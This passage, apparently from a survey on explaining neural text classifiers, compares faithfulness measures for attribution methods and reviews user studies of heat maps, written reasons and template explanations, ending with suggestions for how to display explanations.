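*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines three common measures and finds that they disagree. Infidelity compares the change that the scores predict with the change that actually occurs:

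$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here φ is the list of scores and I is what is subtracted from the input. Comprehensiveness is how far the network's score for the predicted class falls when the top-scoring words are removed. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words are kept. An explanation counts as faithful when its infidelity is low, its comprehensiveness is high and its sufficiency is low.

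The two-word test case is small enough to calculate all three. Removing "not" changes the toy score by −2, removing "good" changes it by −1, and removing both also changes it by −1. The last two columns use only the top word for the negative class:

| Word scores | Infidelity, one word removed | Infidelity, both removed | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, gradient times input | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
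| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Contextual decomposition | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Occlusion scores perfectly if the test removes one word at a time but ties for worst if it removes both words. Contextual decomposition has the worst infidelity but ties for best on the other two measures, because they depend only on which word a method ranks first. The table leaves out contextual decomposition's phrase score of −1, which exactly predicts the effect of removing both words. Choosing the right measure can therefore make almost any of these methods look the most faithful.

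The same happens with real networks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly with each other, and the method that ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another.

An easier check can at least rule out the worst methods. Replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers should change the heat map, since one that stays the same can't be explaining what the network learned. The survey reports that gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a standard form of LRP have passed this check, while guided backpropagation, a method popular for images, has failed. A method can pass and still produce wrong heat maps, because the check only tests whether the map changes with the weights.

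### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much explanation methods disagree about an LSTM that sorts news texts into four topics. They compared the 11 words that LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods each scored highest, about a quarter of an average text. Even two closely related methods, the plain gradient and gradient times input, shared only 61% of their top words, compared with about 25% for two random selections.

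For most pairs of methods, under 10% of the top words also had the same rank in both lists. This measure is strict, because if two methods chose the same words but one put an extra word at the top, every other word would move down one place and the agreement would be zero. The overlap between the lists is a better guide to what an end user would notice.

Of 25 data scientists interviewed in one study, 21 had encountered at work explanation methods that disagreed with each other. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. The explanation an applicant receives may therefore depend on which method an employee prefers.

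When methods disagree, that alone doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether any of them is. Agreement doesn't prove that the scores are faithful either, since two methods can miss the same effect. In the test case, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give "good" a score of 0, although removing the word changes the result.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. Companies would then have fewer conflicting explanations to account for, but the training may make models worse at handling combinations of words. Occlusion, Shapley values and gradient times input agree perfectly on a model that only adds up a score for each word, and such a model can't capture how "not" reverses "good". A company that uses this kind of training should check that its classifier still gets negations right.

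Explanations can also differ between two networks trained on the same data. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026), which studies predictions of how long an engine will last, checks for this by training a second LSTM from another random starting point and comparing the explanations for the same 40 engines. A company that retrains its text classifier every month could run the same check on a fixed set of messages.

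### What the scores cannot guarantee

Some of the uncertainty is mathematical, so better engineering won't remove it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

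They considered someone who uses a score to decide between two possibilities, for example whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. For any such decision rule, they proved that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where the two terms are the worst-case probabilities of being right under each possibility. A coin toss achieves the same. The result holds for any class of models rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks generally are.

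A complete method's score reflects the whole distance from the baseline to the input, so it may not show how the output responds to small changes near the actual input. For example, suppose a model has one input, with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0. The functions x and 3x − 2x² both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. But raising the input slightly would increase the first function and decrease the second.

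Bilodeau and colleagues also warn that a score of zero doesn't mean the model ignores the input. The 0 that integrated gradients gives "good" is an example.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't mean that every SHAP heat map is worthless. The paper also proves that the sign of the score is wrong more than a quarter of the time for a family of very simple curves. In experiments with trained networks, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting the effect of a change. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did on images, and the experiments didn't include text.

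*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar weakness in importance scores for a language model. It used SHAP and integrated gradients to score 116 internal features, then changed each feature and measured the effect. The scores correlated only weakly with the size of the effect, at 0.26 to 0.28, and did not reliably predict its direction. The direction is usually what matters most to a customer, because it determines whether to add or remove something. However, these features are not words, so the figures may not apply to a heat map of a review.

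Scoring groups of inputs can help with part of the problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each input separately fails even for very simple functions if a single group of inputs is correlated, and that scoring whole groups can succeed. The test case also requires a score for the pair to be described exactly.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding which question matters and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. If a user asks whether their removed post would have stayed up without "guaranteed returns", the platform can delete the phrase and run the classifier again. The answer is correct for that edit, whatever the gates did. But the platform can't try every edit, because a 160-word post has 160 possible one-word deletions, 12,720 two-word deletions, and far more possible rewordings. Attribution scores are therefore still useful for choosing which edits to try.

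## What end users make of highlighted words

Even a perfectly faithful heat map helps only users who read it correctly and can act on it. User studies have tested whether people like an explanation and whether it makes them trust the model, helps them predict the model's output (forward simulation), or leads to better decisions. A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, point out that someone may find an explanation of why a claim is misleading both plausible and faithful, and still share the claim.

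Few of these studies tested explanations of recurrent networks. The small user tests by Singh and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, used LSTMs. Most of the larger studies used other kinds of model, and some used invented highlights without any model, so their results are better evidence of how people read highlights than of how well any method explains an LSTM.

### Guessing the class from three words

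In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) used three tasks to compare nine explanation methods on convolutional networks. For Amazon reviews, which the network classified as positive or negative, they hired 367 online workers. For abstracts of scientific papers, which it classified as computer science, mathematics or physics, they recruited 121 people with degrees in technical subjects.

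In one task, participants saw only the three highest-scoring words or phrases and guessed the class of the text. A guess counted as right if it matched the network's prediction. A confident right answer scored 1 and an unsure one 0.5, wrong answers scored the same with a minus sign, and "no preference" scored 0. If everyone answered confidently, an average of 0.7 would mean that 85% of the guesses were right. The table separates the texts that the network classified correctly from those it got wrong:

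| Method | Reviews: network right, wrong | Abstracts: network right, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, words | 0.74, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.64 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.45, 0.08 | 0.49, 0.39 |
| LRP, words | 0.26, −0.01 | 0.36, 0.16 |
| Random phrases | 0.13, 0.12 | 0.32, 0.25 |
| Random words | 0.10, 0.02 | 0.09, 0.04 |

LIME did best overall, and its words pointed people to the network's answer even when that answer was wrong. LRP did much worse, although it was one of the most faithful methods for LSTMs in the previous section. The networks differ, so the results don't conflict. But a method can also score well on this task by highlighting words that people already associate with a class, whether or not those words drove the prediction.

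LRP worked better with phrases of two to four words than with single words. On the abstracts, even random phrases did slightly better overall than LRP's top words, averaging 0.29 against 0.26. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore advise showing LRP's words together with their context.

Another task tested whether people could spot a bad classifier. Participants saw highlights from two networks, one clearly less accurate, and chose the network that seemed more reasonable. On the reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlights. On the abstracts, LRP phrases reached 0.24 when both networks were right, but no method stood out when both were wrong. Participants also tended to prefer whichever explanation highlighted more text, and some marked down a highlight that ran from the end of one sentence into the next. Customers may therefore not notice from heat maps that a company's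 classifier is poor.

The third task came closest to a real decision. Participants had to work out the true class when the network gave its answer a probability below 70%. They saw the network's probabilities and up to three pieces of evidence for and against its answer, but not the text itself. Most followed the network's answer, so they did badly when it was wrong. LRP phrases had the best overall average on the abstracts, at only 0.17.

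The highlights sometimes exposed an error. The network gave one computer science abstract a 48% probability of being physics and only 7% of being computer science. LRP's evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients", a phrase from machine learning, and the participant confidently chose computer science. A hospital coder could catch a wrong diagnosis code this way. But the coder would also have the full note, and this task doesn't show how much highlights help people who can read the text.

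### Predicting what the network will do next

An explanation can reveal a model's prediction without helping anyone understand the model. LIME's weights, for example, add up to a predicted probability, which people can read off. The three-word task has this weakness, and so does Chen and colleagues' test, in which annotators guessed an LSTM's prediction from its top phrase. Hase and Bansal (2020) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Explainable AI* by testing people on texts whose explanations they had not seen.

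For text, Hase and Bansal explained one of the few recurrent networks in this literature, a GRU with attention that classified sentences from film reviews. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Each first studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new texts. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The researchers balanced the texts by whether the network had classified them correctly, so people couldn't succeed by guessing the true sentiment.

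A second test measured counterfactual simulation. Participants saw a text, the network's prediction and an explanation, and had to predict the output for an edited version of that text. Combining both tests, people were right 62.7% of the time on film reviews before seeing any explanations, and 70.7% on a table of personal data from which another network predicted income. The explanations changed this as follows, in percentage points:

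| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Similar example from the training data | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Step-by-step edits that flip the prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant. The margins of error were about 10 points either way, so there could still be a useful benefit for text, but the study provides no good evidence of one.

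The difference between text and tables makes sense because every income record has the same few columns, so what people learn about one column applies to the next record. LIME showed five words per review, or at most 80 words across all 16 examples, and a new review may contain none of them. An author who learns why one post was removed may therefore not know whether the next one will stay up.

Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them with edited texts. They rated the combination of all four among the best, but it didn't clearly improve their predictions. A company that chooses its display by customer satisfaction could easily pick one from which people learn nothing about the classifier.

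### Long words look more important

People can misread how important a highlighted word is, even when the colour shows it directly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 sentences each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence was to a model. A stronger colour meant greater importance. The researchers chose the colours at random instead of taking them from a model, because they wanted to know how people read highlights in general.

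The 7,500 ratings depended on much more than the colours. Participants gave lower ratings to short words, and higher ratings to words in short sentences and words with strong sentiment. Capital letters, a word's grammatical role and its place in the sentence also affected ratings. Ratings shifted as participants worked through the 150 sentences, which matters for an operator who looks at highlights all day. The same problem arose in a German fact-checking task and with real integrated gradients scores.

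*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of these effects, including the effect of word length, using SHAP values on Wikipedia texts. As its title suggests, the words around a highlight also influence how people interpret it.

These distortions are a particular problem for negation. In "The service was not satisfactory", the highlight behind "satisfactory" is four times as wide as the one behind "not" if all letters have the same width. "Satisfactory" also has a clear sentiment of its own, unlike "not". Both effects would lead people to underrate "not", which reverses the meaning, even if the scores were exactly right.

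Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies. Bar charts removed the effect of word length, since a bar's length doesn't depend on the word's. Adjusting the colours to offset the expected misreading reduced the changes over time. A company could use bars for the few most important words or phrases and leave the full text uncoloured, but readers would then have to find each word in the text.

### Showing what counts for and against

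An attention weight or a squared gradient shows how much a word counted, but not whether it counted for or against the prediction. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people cope without that information. Their models predicted wine quality, forest type or income from five attributes, using tabular data rather than text. One group of participants saw bars for and against the prediction, another saw only how strongly attributes supported it, and a third saw no explanation.

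In interviews with 20 students, everyone who saw bars showing whether each attribute counted for or against a classification used the same sensible strategy of roughly adding up the two sides. When the bars did not show this direction, people used several strategies, some of them mistaken. One participant looked only at which attribute had the longer bar and ignored the attributes' values.

In the main study, 335 people predicted the models' outputs, and the researchers inferred each person's strategy from the answers. Between 22% and 35% of those who saw bars without a direction appeared to ignore them. Bars with a direction led to significantly better predictions than no explanation, but only marginally better predictions than bars without a direction. The bars partly reveal the answer, since adding them up produces the prediction. However, people who had practised with either kind of bar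 also did better after the bars were removed, so they had learned something about the model.

If people add up the scores they see, a display that shows whether each word raises or lowers the output works best with methods whose scores add up to that output. With other methods, such as occlusion, a company should tell people not to add the scores.

People may also need a lot of help to read the display. A third of those who tried to join the study, 165 people, could not take part because they failed a few questions about how to read it. A customer who gets a rejection letter has had no tutorial, and a review has far more than five words to explain.

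### Highlights compared with written reasons

Highlights leave the reader to work out why a word counted. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer to have the reasons written out. They showed 166 online shoppers six product reviews, three fake and three genuine, each with two explanations of its classification. One was the review with words coloured by LRP. The other was a short list of reasons, for example that a reviewer bought the same toy for a daughter's Christmas and for a son's birthday.

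Participants compared the two explanations directly. On the scale, −2 meant that the highlights were much better and +2 that the written reasons were:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | +1.33 |
| Understandability | +1.31 |
| Trust | +1.22 |
| Help with the decision | +1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | +1.04 |
| Cognitive load (positive means less effort with written reasons) | +0.83 |

Participants clearly preferred the written reasons, but they seem to have formed one overall impression and repeated it on most of the six measures. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, and trust and help with the decision had a correlation of 0.96. Only cognitive load was fairly distinct, and the preference was weakest there. The study measured help with the decision by asking participants for their opinion, and didn't test whether they became better at spotting fake reviews.

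A more serious problem is that the two explanations came from different systems. LRP explained an existing fake-review classifier, taken from work on transformers by some of the same researchers. ChatGPT wrote the reasons after being prompted to decide for itself whether the review was fake. The prompt also listed cues that ten interviewees had said they used, such as exaggerated praise or excessive detail. In a second prompt, ChatGPT was asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". It never received the classifier's scores, so its reasons may not describe what the classifier did.

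Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure faithfulness. They argue that a faithful explanation nobody understands is also a failure, and that a good one has to fit both the model and the evidence people can see. That aim is reasonable, but they designed their written reasons mainly to fit the evidence people can see. If a platform explained a removed post this way, the person who wrote the post might argue against reasons that played no part in the removal, and the platform would probably not meet its legal duty to explain how it actually reached the decision.

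One of the reasons ChatGPT wrote was wrong. The shopper was looking for an e-book, and the fake review was a garbled plot summary. ChatGPT objected that the reviewer never mentioned the Kindle's screen or battery, as if the product were a reading device. The verdict was correct, and other reasons were sound, including that the review contradicted itself. But the wrong reason was written as fluently as the sound ones.

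The comparison also put highlights at a disadvantage. The highlighted version showed the review in lower case without punctuation and did not indicate why any word mattered. Fake and genuine reviews also use much the same vocabulary, so single words reveal little about whether a review is fake. Naveed and colleagues expect highlights to work better for tasks such as sentiment classification, where certain words are typical of each class.

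For designing a display, the participants' comments are more useful than the averages. One participant asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". Several suggested combining brief written reasons with a few highlights. Some found the written explanations too long or repetitive, and a few liked the highlights because they were quick to read.

### When the highlight is partly wrong

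Shoppers in that study could not know whether either explanation was faithful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (March 2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when a highlight is wrong to a known degree. They used line charts instead of text, and a simulated AI whose rule they had set. A small peak somewhere in the line meant class A, and a small dip meant class B. The rest of the line had similar ups and downs, so people needed the highlight to find the right place.

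Each of the 200 participants saw highlights at one of four quality levels, with 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlight in the right place. They practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
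| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70% and 55%, people did little better than guessing. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the true difference could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. A small improvement in faithfulness may therefore make no difference to users, but the study doesn't show how small the improvement would have to be.

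Even highlights that were entirely in the right place helped only some participants. Of the 51 who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 charts right, while many of the others stayed close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could correctly describe the rule. Some participants in every group described the coloured area but not the line underneath, so they may not have understood what the highlight was for.

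People also judged their own understanding poorly, so a misleading heat map may leave an end user feeling well informed. With perfect highlights, 59% agreed they understood how the AI worked. With the worst highlights, 37% still agreed, although that group's predictions were barely better than chance.

These results don't apply directly to text. The percentages describe how much of a highlight falls on one known stretch of a line, so they can't be compared with the faithfulness scores in the previous section. Readers also know what "not good" means before they see any colours, which could help them notice an odd highlight or lead them to assume that the network reads the phrase as they do. Because everyone saw a highlight, the study can't show whether a bad highlight is worse than none.

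Baer and colleagues cite three experiments in which clearly wrong explanations made people worse at tasks such as identifying birds or solving logic puzzles. In one, on architectural styles, the explanations were written texts, and people who had seen wrong ones also did worse later, when they worked without the AI.

### Turning scores into sentences

A company can give written reasons without inventing them by putting the attribution scores into words. Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) compared these descriptions with rationales that models write about their own answers. The study explained three language models, each with seven or eight billion weights, that answered questions about a short passage. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, stood in for the user and predicted how each model would answer a second question about the same passage, with and without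 an explanation of the first answer.

The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions:

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Template that quotes the top-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template that quotes a sentence and its top words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
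| Reason that the model wrote after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attributions rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Template that quotes only the top words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The templates used plain wording, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by a quotation. Quoting a whole sentence helped far more than quoting single words. Most of the benefit disappeared when a language model rewrote the same kind of evidence as smoother prose, perhaps because the new wording left out details. The shoppers' strong preference for fluent text may therefore not mean that such text helps users more.

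Step-by-step reasoning helped most, partly because it contained information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. The reasoning could therefore provide most of its benefit while revealing little about how Llama in particular worked.

An LSTM classifier outputs only probabilities, so it can't write such reasoning. Its owner can fill in a template from attribution scores or ask a language model to write a reason. Using a language model risks repeating what happened with the fake reviews, unless someone checks each statement against the classifier.

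Hong and Roth's results are only suggestive for end users, because the predictions came from GPT-5-mini rather than people. They say it is an open question how closely its predictions match what people would understand. Single words may also be more useful in sentiment classification than in answering questions, because a word like "awful" means much the same wherever it appears.

### Choosing a display

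Taken together, the studies support showing whether each piece of evidence counted for or against the decision, and showing phrases rather than isolated words. Bars are a better choice than colours when the words differ a lot in length. There is also reason to add a sentence on why a word counted, provided that it comes from the classifier. For "The food was not good", the explanation could read:

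> The system rated this review negative. The phrase "not good" counted against it, although "good" on its own would have counted in favour. Without "not", the system would have rated the review positive.

A program could fill in this template by running the toy classifier on the full review, on "not good", on "good", and on the review without "not". The scores are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Anyone with access to the classifier can repeat these runs to check every sentence, which they can't do with ChatGPT's reasons for calling a review fake.

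For a long review, the program would need attribution scores to decide which phrases to mention. Nobody has established how many to show. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used up to three, and Hase and Bansal showed LIME's top five. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that more scores with a direction led to better predictions, up to the nine they tried, but their users were simulated.

No study described here tested a display like this with end users of a recurrent classifier. It is also unknown whether people notice when highlights on a text are unfaithful, or whether authors who see highlights win more appeals. A hospital could start with the simplest of these questions by giving coders suggested codes, some of them wrong, and comparing how many errors they catch when shown the label alone, the network's probability, highlights, or a template.
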